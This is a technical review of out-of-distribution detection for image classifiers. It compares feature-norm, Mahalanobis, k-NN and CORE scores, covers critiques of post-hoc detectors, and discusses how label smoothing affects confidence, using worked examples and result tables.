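Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the L1 norm detects OOD inputs for the same reasons that a classifier's confidence does, because the norm equals the maximum logit of a second classifier hidden inside the network.

Their construction starts from a network without biases that uses ReLU or a similar activation function. For any hidden layer with activations a, they write the final logits as C·a, where the matrix C collects the effect of all the later layers on the given input. For the last hidden layer, C is simply W. They then replace each positive entry of C with +1 and every other entry with −1. The resulting matrix B defines the hidden classifier, whose logits are B·a.

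In a ReLU network no activation is negative, so the L1 norm is the sum of all the activations. The hidden logit for class k is the sum of the activations with a +1 in row k minus the sum of those with a −1. The norm therefore exceeds the logit by twice the total activation of the units marked −1, and the two are equal when every active unit has a +1.

The theorem by Park and colleagues says that the norm converges to the hidden classifier's maximum logit as training lines up the on-off pattern of the units with the signs in the correct class's row. For the general case they give an error bound:

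0 ≤ ‖a‖₁ − (hidden logit for k) ≤ (largest activation) × ‖sign(a) − b_k‖₁

where b_k is row k of B and sign(a) is +1 for active units and −1 for inactive ones. Each unit whose state disagrees with the row adds 2 to the last factor. The convergence requires training to raise the cosine between a and the correct class's row enough, and to lower the cosines with the other rows enough. Park and colleagues checked this on a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. As training went on, the hidden classifiers became more accurate, the sign disagreements became rarer, and the gap between norm and maximum logit shrank.

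A two-class example shows the scope of the theorem. The classes' rows of B are (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1, +1).

| Feature vector | Largest hidden logit | L1 norm | L2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 3, 1, 0) | 8 | 10 | 6.78 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 0 | 12 | 6.00 |

The first vector mostly fits class one, and its L1 norm is close to its hidden logit. The second fits neither class, so the hidden classifier scores neither class above the other, but its L1 norm is larger. The lower bound in the theorem only guarantees that the norm is at least as large as the hidden logit. A vector can therefore have a low hidden logit and a large norm unless the signs also line up, and training enforces that only for ID images. Park and colleagues' corollary that OOD norms are smaller keeps the alignment condition and assumes that the hidden classifier has low confidence on OOD inputs. The theorem is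 therefore a better explanation of why the norm tracks confidence on ID images than of why OOD images should have small norms.

### Training with other labels

The theorem does not depend on what the classes mean. To test this, Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images under five labelling schemes and used the L1 norm of the last hidden layer as the score.

| Labels | Norm separates OOD from training images | Result carries over to ID test images |
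| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary object classes | Yes | Yes |
| Each image its own class, with random alterations of the image | Yes | Yes |
| Each image its own class, no alterations | Yes | No |
| Two classes assigned at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | Nothing to carry over |

Learning to tell images apart, on any basis, was enough to give the training images larger feature norms than OOD images. New ID images also get larger norms, but only when the images in a class have something in common, because with random labels the network can only memorise the training images.

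Park and colleagues link this to how evenly each unit splits the ID images between those that activate it and those that don't, which they measure as an entropy. To distinguish classes, a network needs units that are on for some classes and off for others. If every image has the same label, a unit can stay in one state for all of them. Across the four schemes that distinguish images, higher entropy went with better detection by the norm, but the fifth showed no consistent relation.

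### Counting the inactive units

A ReLU outputs zero for every unit it switches off, however strongly the input pushed against that unit. The L1 norm therefore records how strongly the active units respond but misses the fact that the others are off. In a trained network ID images tend to switch off more units than OOD images do, and this lowers their L1 norm. Park and colleagues correct for it with the negative-aware norm:

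NAN(z) = ‖z‖₁ / ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active units. With a ReLU this is the average activation of the units that are on. In the example above, (6, 3, 1, 0) scores 3.33 and (3, 3, 3, 3) scores 3.00, which reverses their order under the L1 norm.

The division makes an enormous difference on ImageNet and a modest one on CIFAR-10:

| Score | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 |
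| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 norm | 57.99% | 95.22% | 92.40% | 43.00% |
| Negative-aware norm | 92.32% | 31.59% | 94.90% | 30.10% |

On ImageNet the plain norm was not far above chance, so most of the information was in how many units were active. The corrected score beat both MSP (86.9%) and energy (90.4%) on the same network. On Textures it did worse than distance-based scores, reaching 88.1% against 97.0% for the best of them. Park and colleagues attribute this to the overconfidence that any classifier can show on far-OOD inputs. The score also needs no labels, and it reached 87.6% on a ResNet-50 trained without them.

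The ImageNet figure of 57.99% is for the L1 norm, and the L2 norm could behave differently. If k units are active and each has the value a, the L1 norm is k·a, the negative-aware norm is a, and the L2 norm is √k·a, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The L2 norm is therefore less biased than the L1 norm towards vectors with many active units, and it ranks the two vectors in the example correctly. The network also matters. Park and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes the rest apart, and fitted the final layer afterwards. For a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary cross-entropy, a plot by Zhang and Xiang shows an average AUROC above 80% for the plain norm on a similar group of test sets.

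### Does cross-entropy make all features equally long?

In *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024) argue that cross-entropy training tends to make the plain norm a weak score. Earlier theory gives a lower bound on the loss for features of limited length, and a network can reach that bound only if all its features have equal length and the class directions lie at equal angles. Neural collapse approaches this arrangement. They argue that as training makes the norms more alike, the length of z stops carrying information about the individual image.

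Their experiments support the first part of this. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the norms of ID images varied less and less as training continued. Using the L2 norm as the score, they got these AUROCs from five kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 82.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
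| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 77.7% | 77.8% |
| Compact transformer | 62.2% | 70.9% | 76.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% |

The feature norm of a ResNet-18 trained on traffic signs did no better than chance, with 50.5% on SVHN and 45.7% on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, training with normalised features raised the result on SVHN from 77.8% to 97.4%, so the architecture does not prevent the norm from working.

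The argument that equal norms among ID images make the norm a bad score also requires OOD features to end up at the same length. If every ID vector had length 10 and every OOD vector had length 9, detection would be perfect, and a narrow spread of ID norms would help. Haas and colleagues address this by suggesting that the network reaches equal norms by learning filters that produce about the same length for any input. In their ResNet-18, photographs from CIFAR-10, house numbers, Gaussian noise and CIFAR-10 images with scrambled pixels all had nearly the same average norm. But the AUROC of 77.8% on SVHN means that small differences remained, mostly in the expected direction.

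To explain how Park and colleagues got 92.40% from the plain norm on CIFAR-10, Haas and colleagues cite 800 epochs (passes through the training data), a temperature parameter, and an extra multi-layer head on top of the ResNet-18, much wider than the encoder's own output. The long training is hard to reconcile with their own theory, because longer training brings a network closer to neural collapse and so should make the norm worse. Their comparison can't settle this because it doesn't include plain networks trained for different numbers of epochs.

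The added head is a more convincing explanation. It changes which vector the score measures, and Park and colleagues found that the width of the last hidden layer affects the results. Haas and colleagues also remark that normalising the output of such a head differs from using the encoder's features directly. If the head's output was normalised during training, as this suggests, the 92.40% is not a result for an ordinary classifier. Haas and colleagues' setup also differed in using the L2 norm and ResNets that had leaky ReLUs, which let small negative values through, and a constraint on how far each layer can stretch its input.

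Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, looked at networks that people download, mostly large ImageNet models. They conclude that OOD features are not generally shorter than ID ones, and attribute the earlier finding to "strong over-training and simple networks". In some of their models, OOD features were longer. Their evidence also counts against equal norms. In a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the feature norms of the training images varied widely, both within and between classes. One vision transformer trained with a careful mix of augmentation and regularisation had much more uniform norms, so high accuracy does not determine how much the norms vary.

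Both sides' findings therefore hold for the networks they tested, but not for all networks. For an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy, the results of Haas and colleagues and Zhang and Xiang are probably the better guide, and there the plain norm of the last layer ranges from useless to moderately good. The theorem of Park and colleagues is compatible with that range, since it implies that the norm is only as good as the alignment it depends on.

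### Which layer to measure

The norm may also fail because it comes from the wrong layer. Yu and colleagues found that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images strongly activated the last block of layers but not the block before it. They therefore compute the norm from feature maps inside the network. These are the grids of activations that a convolutional block produces before the network averages each grid into one number. Their score, FeatureNorm, sets negative values to zero, takes the L2 norm of each map, and averages these norms.

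To choose a block without using any OOD data, the method cuts each training image into a 3×3 grid and shuffles the pieces. The shuffled image keeps its colours and textures but no longer shows a recognisable object. For each block, the method divides the FeatureNorm of the original image by that of the shuffled version and averages this ratio over the training set. It then uses the block with the highest average.

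| Network and training set | Chosen block | FeatureNorm AUROC | Energy AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | Second to last | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Third to last | 91.2% | 91.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Second to last | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Last | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| MobileNetV3, ImageNet | Last | 90.3% | 87.5% |

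The two smaller CIFAR-10 networks were trained for 100 epochs and the WideResNet for 200, so the feature norm can be a good score without very long training.

FeatureNorm does worse on some OOD datasets than its averages suggest. On the ResNet-18, it reached 98.7% on SVHN but only 84.6% on Places365 scenes, where MSP reached 88.4%. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap to the images' visual complexity. SVHN's house numbers are simple and activate few filters until the last block. Detailed images activate the edge detectors in the early blocks, sometimes more than ID images do, and their norms fall only in deeper blocks that respond to whole objects. OOD images about as complex as the training images are the hardest to detect, and Haas and colleagues note that the method does not work well on near-OOD inputs.

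The order of operations within a block also affects detection. A standard ResNet block applies a convolution, then batch normalisation, then a ReLU. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using statistics from the training data, and Yu and colleagues argue that this inflates the activations of OOD images. When they moved the convolution to the end of the block, the ResNet-18's average AUROC rose from 94.4% to 95.9%, and its AUROC on Places365 rose from 84.6% to 90.8%.

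They also used the split into length and angle to improve the logits, by keeping the direction of z but replacing its length with the norm from the chosen block. This raised the ResNet-18's AUROC from 91.9% to 94.7% for MSP and from 94.1% to 96.7% for energy. Here the last layer's direction was useful for detection, but its length made the logit-based scores less accurate.

Park and colleagues had found the opposite, that the norm works better in deeper layers and best in the last. The two results may not conflict, because Park and colleagues' plot compares layers 5, 9, 13 and 17, which are the ends of the four stages in a standard ResNet-18. The block that Yu and colleagues chose ends at layer 15.

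### Why unfamiliar inputs can have shorter features

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how features shrink. The weight matrix of a trained layer responds strongly to a few directions and weakly to the rest. Activations from training images lie mostly along the strong directions, but those from an unfamiliar image lie partly outside them, so the layer passes on a smaller signal. For example, a layer that responds only to the first of two coordinates turns (3, 0.5) into 3 but (0.5, 3) into 0.5, although the two vectors are equally long. Small losses at successive layers add up until the biases dominate the output.

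Kang and colleagues measured this in a four-layer network on increasingly rotated MNIST digits and in a ResNet-20 on increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 images. As the distortion grew, the signal in the later layers shrank steadily, and a smaller share of the activations lay along the strong directions. They also found that if a late layer received no signal, the network's output would be close to the best prediction one can make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data.

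Their theory covers a simplified case: deep ReLU networks without biases, two classes, inputs of bounded norm, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If such a network fits its training data with a good margin, its features on ID inputs have a large norm on average. For deep and wide enough networks, they also prove that each layer has a single important direction, and that the output can't stay large if the activations at any one layer have little or no component along it. They don't prove that this happens for OOD inputs, but they suppose that it usually does because training never adjusts the network to them.

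In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave an earlier explanation based on how features move during training. They observed that in a network with random initial weights, ID and OOD inputs both have features close to one common point. Each training step moves an input's features by an amount that depends on how similar the input is to the training images. Two inputs count as similar if the same adjustments to the weights would change the features of both. Features of training images move far from the common point, while those of dissimilar inputs mostly stay near it. In a network trained on faces, non-face images had features nearest the common point, followed by poor-quality faces and then good ones.

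This predicts small norms for OOD features only if the common point lies near the origin. Huang and colleagues avoid that assumption by measuring each feature's distance from the common point itself, which they estimate by feeding the network random noise.

Neither explanation covers every input. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial images, which are altered deliberately to mislead the network, do not follow their pattern, and they say they can't yet predict when it will hold. Their distorted images still showed classes the network had learned, so they test something different from sharp photographs of new objects. The noise images of Haas and colleagues don't fit the pattern either, because the features were about as long as those of real photographs.

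The limit on the length of the inputs also matters. As inputs grow along the path that Hein and colleagues studied, the differences between the logits grow without bound, and since the final layer's weights are fixed, z must too. Far enough along the path, the input has a larger feature norm than any training image, so it scores as more familiar.

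## Distance scores in feature space

Researchers call both the feature norm and the distance scores "feature-based", but they measure different things. The norm is the length of z and can be computed from z alone. A distance score measures how far z lies from the features of the training images, so it needs a stored copy or summary of those features. A feature vector can be long and still lie far from all the training features.

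### Nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score works in three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and store their feature vectors.
2. For a new input, compute the distance from z to every stored vector.
3. Take the k-th smallest distance and put a minus sign in front, so that high values indicate ID inputs.

Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first keeps one stray training image from making an OOD input look in-distribution. The usual version divides every vector, stored or new, by its L2 norm before step 2. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the distance in this version depends only on the vectors' directions and not on their original lengths.

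The Mahalanobis score replaces the stored vectors with a summary:

1. Average the training features of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training feature its own class mean, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from what remains.
3. For a new input, compute its distance to each class, d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
4. Take the smallest of these distances and put a minus sign in front.

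Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. If features have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the distance along the first axis and 16 along the second. The score models each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features.

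A two-dimensional example shows how the scores can disagree. Class A has training features (8, 1), (10, 1), (9, 0) and (9, 2), and class B has their mirror images, (1, 8), (1, 10), (0, 9) and (2, 9). The class means are (9, 1) and (1, 9). Σ has 0.5 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the Mahalanobis distance is twice the ordinary squared distance. With k = 2, three new inputs get these values:

| Feature vector | L2 norm | k-NN distance | k-NN distance, unit length | Mahalanobis distance |
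| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 2), near class A | 8.25 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 4 |
| (8, 8), long, new direction | 11.31 | 6.08 | 0.56 | 100 |
| (0.8, 0.1), short, familiar direction | 0.81 | 7.90 | 0.02 | 136 |

The vector (8, 8) is longer than any training feature, so the norm score accepts it and ranks it as the most in-distribution of the three. All the distance scores reject it because it lies halfway between the two classes. The short vector points in the same direction as the training feature (8, 1), so k-NN with unit-length features accepts it. The norm score and the two distance scores that depend on length reject it.

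### How feature length distorts the Mahalanobis score

The clusters in the example are tight and have the same shape. Müller and Hein studied what happens when clusters are looser or differ in shape, starting with the two ImageNet transformers described earlier. One is a SwinV2, whose feature norms vary widely, and the other is a less accurate vision transformer (ViT), whose norms are much more uniform. The Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted 58.2% of NINCO images with the SwinV2 but only 31.3% with the ViT.

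They trace the difference to the feature norms. The SwinV2's feature vectors have 1,024 dimensions. If they followed a Gaussian distribution, random deviations would largely average out across that many dimensions and the vectors should all be about equally long, but they were not. Longer feature vectors also had larger Mahalanobis distances, for both ID and OOD images.

To test this, Müller and Hein multiplied the SwinV2's OOD features by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. Doubling the OOD features brought the error on NINCO to zero. The detector accepted every OOD image when their features were halved, and also when they were all set to the zero vector.

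The Mahalanobis score can accept a vector of zeros as ID if Σ is broad enough. The average distance of the training features from their own class means always equals the number of dimensions, which is 1,024 here. The zero vector's distance from class c is μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c. If this is less than about 1,024 for even one class, the zero vector looks like an ordinary ID feature. In the two-dimensional example, the average is 2 and the zero vector's distance is 164, so the score rejects it.

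In a network like the SwinV2, a short feature therefore makes an image more likely to be classed as OOD by the feature norm, but as ID by the Mahalanobis score. This also explains why the Mahalanobis score often missed black or single-colour images, which tend to produce short features. The longer OOD features that Müller and Hein found in some networks came from the natural photographs in NINCO, and appeared both with and without pre-training on a larger dataset.

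Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature by its L2 norm before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This cut the SwinV2's error on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD test sets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 simple tests with synthetic images on three networks, counting an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. The ordinary score failed 5, 10 and 14 tests on the three networks, and the normalised score failed none.

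The average error rose on three of the 44 networks. Two were the ViT above and a larger version of it, whose feature norms were already nearly uniform. The third was a ResNet-50. Its FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD ones, so feature length evidently helped this network with far-OOD images.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a much smaller gain from normalising, which lowered the average FPR95 over 12 transformers from 37.2% to 36.0%. The choice of networks may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results, but probably not all of it. For a DeiT3 transformer pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, Müller and Hein report a fall from 39.8% to 32.5%, while Janiak and colleagues report a fall from 37.6% to 35.6%.

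Janiak and colleagues also vary the degree of normalisation by dividing z by ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the feature unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. The best β varied widely with the network and the OOD test set, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They propose choosing β from the geometry of the ID features alone, which lowered the average slightly further, to 35.3%. Full normalisation is a good default, but feature length is informative in some networks.

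### The part of z that no logit can see

Distance scores can also use information that is missing from the logits. Suppose a final layer has two classes with weight rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no offsets. The feature vectors (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 6) then both produce the logits (5, 1), so they have the same MSP, maximum logit and energy. The feature norm rises from 5.10 to 7.87, so the second vector scores as more familiar under the norm. A distance score would reject that vector if the third coordinate were always near zero in training.

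When the feature vector z has more dimensions than there are classes, some directions in feature space must have no effect on the logits. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so it has at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind. A ViT-B has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so it may have none.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, use a looser definition that works for both. They split z into a part along the weight row of the predicted class, w, and a residual at right angles to it:

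z_∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w

z_⊥ = z − z_∥

The residual doesn't affect the predicted class's logit, but it can affect other logits. In the example above, the residual of (5, 1, 6) is (0, 1, 6), and its middle coordinate sets the second logit. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate when they describe the residual as everything the classifier discards.

CORE relies on the finding that residuals of ID images from the same class tend to point in a similar direction. For each class, it averages the residuals of some training images and scales the result to length 1. For a new input, it computes the cosine between the residual and the average direction of the predicted class. It then standardises this cosine and the energy score, using their means and standard deviations on ID data, and adds the two. A poorly aligned residual can therefore lower the combined score of an OOD image that has a high energy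 score.

In the two cases Yang and colleagues plotted, the correlation between the two parts was 0.30 and 0.40, which is low enough for each part to correct some of the other's mistakes. They argue that the parts fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular components. But perpendicular vectors can still be statistically related, and energy uses all the logits, including those that depend on the residual.

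### Convolutional networks and transformers

Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other scores on three convolutional networks and two transformers. These are the average AUROCs over eight OOD test sets, with all the training images available to the scores that need them:

| Network and training set | Energy | k-NN | Normalised Mahalanobis | CORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 81.5% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
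| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 87.5% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.3% | 77.8% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 91.0% |

The normalised Mahalanobis score beat energy on all five networks, by 0.8 to 3.7 points on the convolutional ones and by about 6 points on the transformers. The residual also differed more between ID and OOD images in the transformers, where its average cosine with the class direction was 0.27 to 0.33 higher for ID images, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 higher in the convolutional networks. Used without energy, the residual's direction did better than energy on the three ImageNet networks and worse on the two CIFAR-100 ones. CORE was not the best score on CIFAR-100 either, as a combination of Mahalanobis and k-NN distances reached 87.7% on the ResNet-18.

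The k-NN score needs a lot of training data. With 1% of the ImageNet training images, about 13 per class, its AUROC on the ViT fell from 77.8% to 44.8%, which is worse than chance. CORE's AUROC fell by less than one percentage point. Yang and colleagues attribute k-NN's failures to hubness, the tendency of a few points in high-dimensional space to become the nearest neighbours of very many others.

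Architecture is probably not the main reason for these differences. Müller and Hein's results include two ResNet-50s trained differently, the second with a contrastive loss. The plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 49.5% on the first and 95.5% on the second, and normalising the features lowered the second figure to 44.5%. Energy had an FPR95 of 95.9% on the first and 47.3% on the second. Among all 44 networks, the lowest error on NINCO, 18.4%, came from a convolutional network, a large ConvNeXtV2 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

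Pre-training seems to matter more. On CIFAR-100, normalised Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 72.9% with a ResNet-18, 42.7% with a pre-trained ConvNeXt and 18.9% with a pre-trained ViT.

### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that logit and feature scores both measure the wrong thing, and that no score of either kind can fix this. An OOD detector should establish whether an input comes from a different distribution, but logit scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, and feature scores measure whether the features are unusual. Training a network only on ID classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes other classes from them.

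Li and colleagues' clearest example is a ResNet-18 that classified three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, with 95% accuracy after being trained on them. That task doesn't require telling cats from dogs, and when the researchers showed the model dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. Logit scores can't help in such a case, since the logits are computed from the same features.

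To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, although a real detector would not have the OOD features. They treat this "oracle" classifier's remaining error as irreducible. It could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, the hardest OOD set.

A second problem is that the useful differences may lie in a few directions of feature space and be obscured by the others. When Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose how many principal components to keep, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. The components that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a practitioner can't choose them in advance.

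They also found that detection on a ResNet-50 steadily improved as they moved Σ towards the identity matrix, where the Mahalanobis distance becomes an ordinary squared distance, even though the Gaussian model then fitted the ID features less well. This complicates Müller and Hein's explanation that normalisation helps because it makes the Gaussian assumptions fit better. A better fit may often accompany better detection without causing it.

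Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with a detector that records how a network's features respond when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs with AUROCs of 87% to 100%. No detector fitted to ID data alone matched it, so these detectors did not fully use the information available.

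Li and colleagues report two ways that logit scores can fail. ID images can be ambiguous, and for ImageNet images that contain objects from several classes, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. OOD images can also get confident predictions, and all the logit scores they tested performed at about chance on the "striped" class of Textures. Their language example is weaker evidence. A model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, as ID. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so accepting its examples is arguably correct.

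Combining the families does not answer the objection. Li and colleagues added MSP to the Mahalanobis score and found no consistent gain. CORE is a more successful combination, but it also depends on out-of-distribution features differing from in-distribution ones. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it did about 2 points worse than the best of the compared scores at detecting CIFAR-10 images, which are similar to the training images.

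The best reply is to drop the assumption that the network has seen only the ID classes. Pre-training an encoder on a huge and varied set of images encourages it to learn the difference between cats and dogs, even if the task involves only cats. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, give the strongest evidence for this, although they do not address the critique directly. They froze three sizes of DINOv3, a vision transformer pre-trained without labels, and fitted a Mahalanobis score with a single mean and covariance for all the ID images.

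| AUROC | Small | Base | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| 200 ImageNet classes against NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
| 200 ImageNet classes against SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |

Barkley and colleagues also tried a much more complex detector on the same features. Averaged over the two ImageNet tests, it trailed the Mahalanobis score by 9 points with the small encoder but by only half a point with the large one, so the choice of score mattered little when the features were good enough.

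Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes helps but argue that it does not remove the problem. With DINOv2, a very large transformer from the previous generation, their oracle still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best real score did worse. The 5% is an estimate, because the oracle is linear and a score with curved boundaries, such as the Mahalanobis distance, could in principle beat it. But Barkley and colleagues' results also leave an error of 9 to 14 points on the ImageNet tests.

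The critique therefore applies most strongly to classifiers trained from scratch on a few classes, like the cat, airplane and truck network. In these classifiers, the training method determines which differences between images remain in z, and a post-hoc score cannot recover differences that training has removed.

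## Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces one-hot targets with softer ones. Its strength a lies between 0 and 1, and with K classes (C in the formulas above) the targets are:

correct class: 1 − a + a/K

each other class: a/K

With ten classes and the common setting a = 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each.

### The optimal logit gap

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the best gap between the correct logit and each of the others is

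ln((1 − a + a/K) / (a/K)) = ln(1 + K(1 − a)/a)

For K = 10 and a = 0.1 this is ln 91, or 4.51. One-hot labels have no such optimum. If the wrong logits are all equal and the correct one is larger by g, the smoothed loss is

ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−g)) + g · a(K − 1)/K

The first term is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the gap g grows, and the second is a penalty proportional to g. In the ten-class example, increasing the gap from 4.51 to 8 lowers the ordinary loss from 0.094 to 0.003 but raises the smoothed loss from 0.50 to 0.72. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also treats smoothing as a soft penalty on the distances between logits.

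The gap determines the maximum softmax probability (MSP), but the energy score also depends on the average logit. If the logits in the ten-class example average zero, the correct logit is 4.06, the others are −0.45, and the energy score is 4.15. The table gives the values for an image that the network fits exactly, and the lowest energy score possible when the logits average zero, which occurs when they are all zero.

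| Classes | Strength | Optimal gap | MSP | Energy | Lowest energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 6.90 | 0.991 | 6.22 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.51 | 0.910 | 4.15 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.19 | 0.730 | 3.19 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 6.80 | 0.901 | 6.84 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.11 | 0.900 | 9.20 | 6.91 |

A zero average logit is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) report an average of about 0.003 for a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing on ImageNet. Experiments also confirm the predicted shrinkage. In *Well-Classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that smoothing cut the average correct-class logit from 27 to 4 on MNIST and from 15.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10.

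### Why a cap on confidence can reduce separation

Detection depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinking the logits does not in itself harm it. Suppose a ten-class network trained on one-hot labels gives an ID image a logit gap of 12 and an OOD image a gap of 6. Smoothing reduces the ID gap to about 4.5. If the OOD gap shrinks by the same factor, to 2.25, the ID image still ranks higher. If the OOD gap shrinks only to 5, the OOD image ranks higher by MSP, and also by maximum logit and energy if each image's logits average zero and all but the largest are equal.

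Label smoothing penalises training images whose gap exceeds the optimum, so ID images lose the advantage of very large gaps. OOD images are not included in the loss. Their gaps shrink somewhat because they pass through the same weights, but the derivation doesn't establish by how much, or rule out that some end up above 4.51 in this example. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether smoothing harms detection.

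### Uneven effects on confidence

Xia and colleagues studied a related problem, selective classification, in which a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is low. Here all the images belong to known classes, and a good score ranks correct predictions above mistakes. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and trained another network to label each pixel of street scenes. For each network, they varied only the smoothing strength, and they left out Mixup and CutMix because those also alter the labels.

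Label smoothing made MSP worse at ranking predictions in every case, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. The smoothed networks had to reject almost all ImageNet images to keep the error rate among the accepted ones at 1%.

This is odd at first sight, because smoothing the true class probabilities lowers the top one without changing how images rank. A network that matched the smoothed targets everywhere would rank its predictions exactly as before. Xia and colleagues argue that the damage comes from uneven fit. They compare the gradients of the smoothed and ordinary losses at the same logits. For the largest logit, the difference is

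a(1 − P_error) − a/K

where P_error is the probability that the prediction is wrong. With ten classes and a = 0.1, this is 0.09 for a training image the network gets right and −0.01 for one it gets wrong. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so smoothing pushes the top logit down on correct predictions and very slightly up on mistakes.

That describes single training steps and doesn't determine the final logits, so Xia and colleagues checked the trained networks on new images. In the smoothed ResNet-50, mistakes had larger maximum logits than correct predictions with the same MSP. In the network trained on one-hot labels, the maximum logits of the two groups were about equal.

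This affects energy because S_E = f_max − log MSP. If two images have the same MSP, their energies differ by exactly as much as their maximum logits. In the smoothed network, energy is therefore higher for mistakes than for correct predictions with the same MSP. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing made energy much worse as a score for selective classification, where it was already much worse than MSP. They left OOD detection to future work.

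Their closest test to OOD detection adds ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes, to the ordinary photographs. The drawings look unlike the training images, but they are not OOD in the sense used here because their classes are known. The table shows what each ResNet-50 accepted when it kept the 10% of the combined set with the highest confidence.

| Smoothing strength | Drawings accepted | Of these, misclassified | Drawings as share of accepted images |
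| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,148 | 74 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 | 18.3% |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 | 25.1% |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 | 26.0% |

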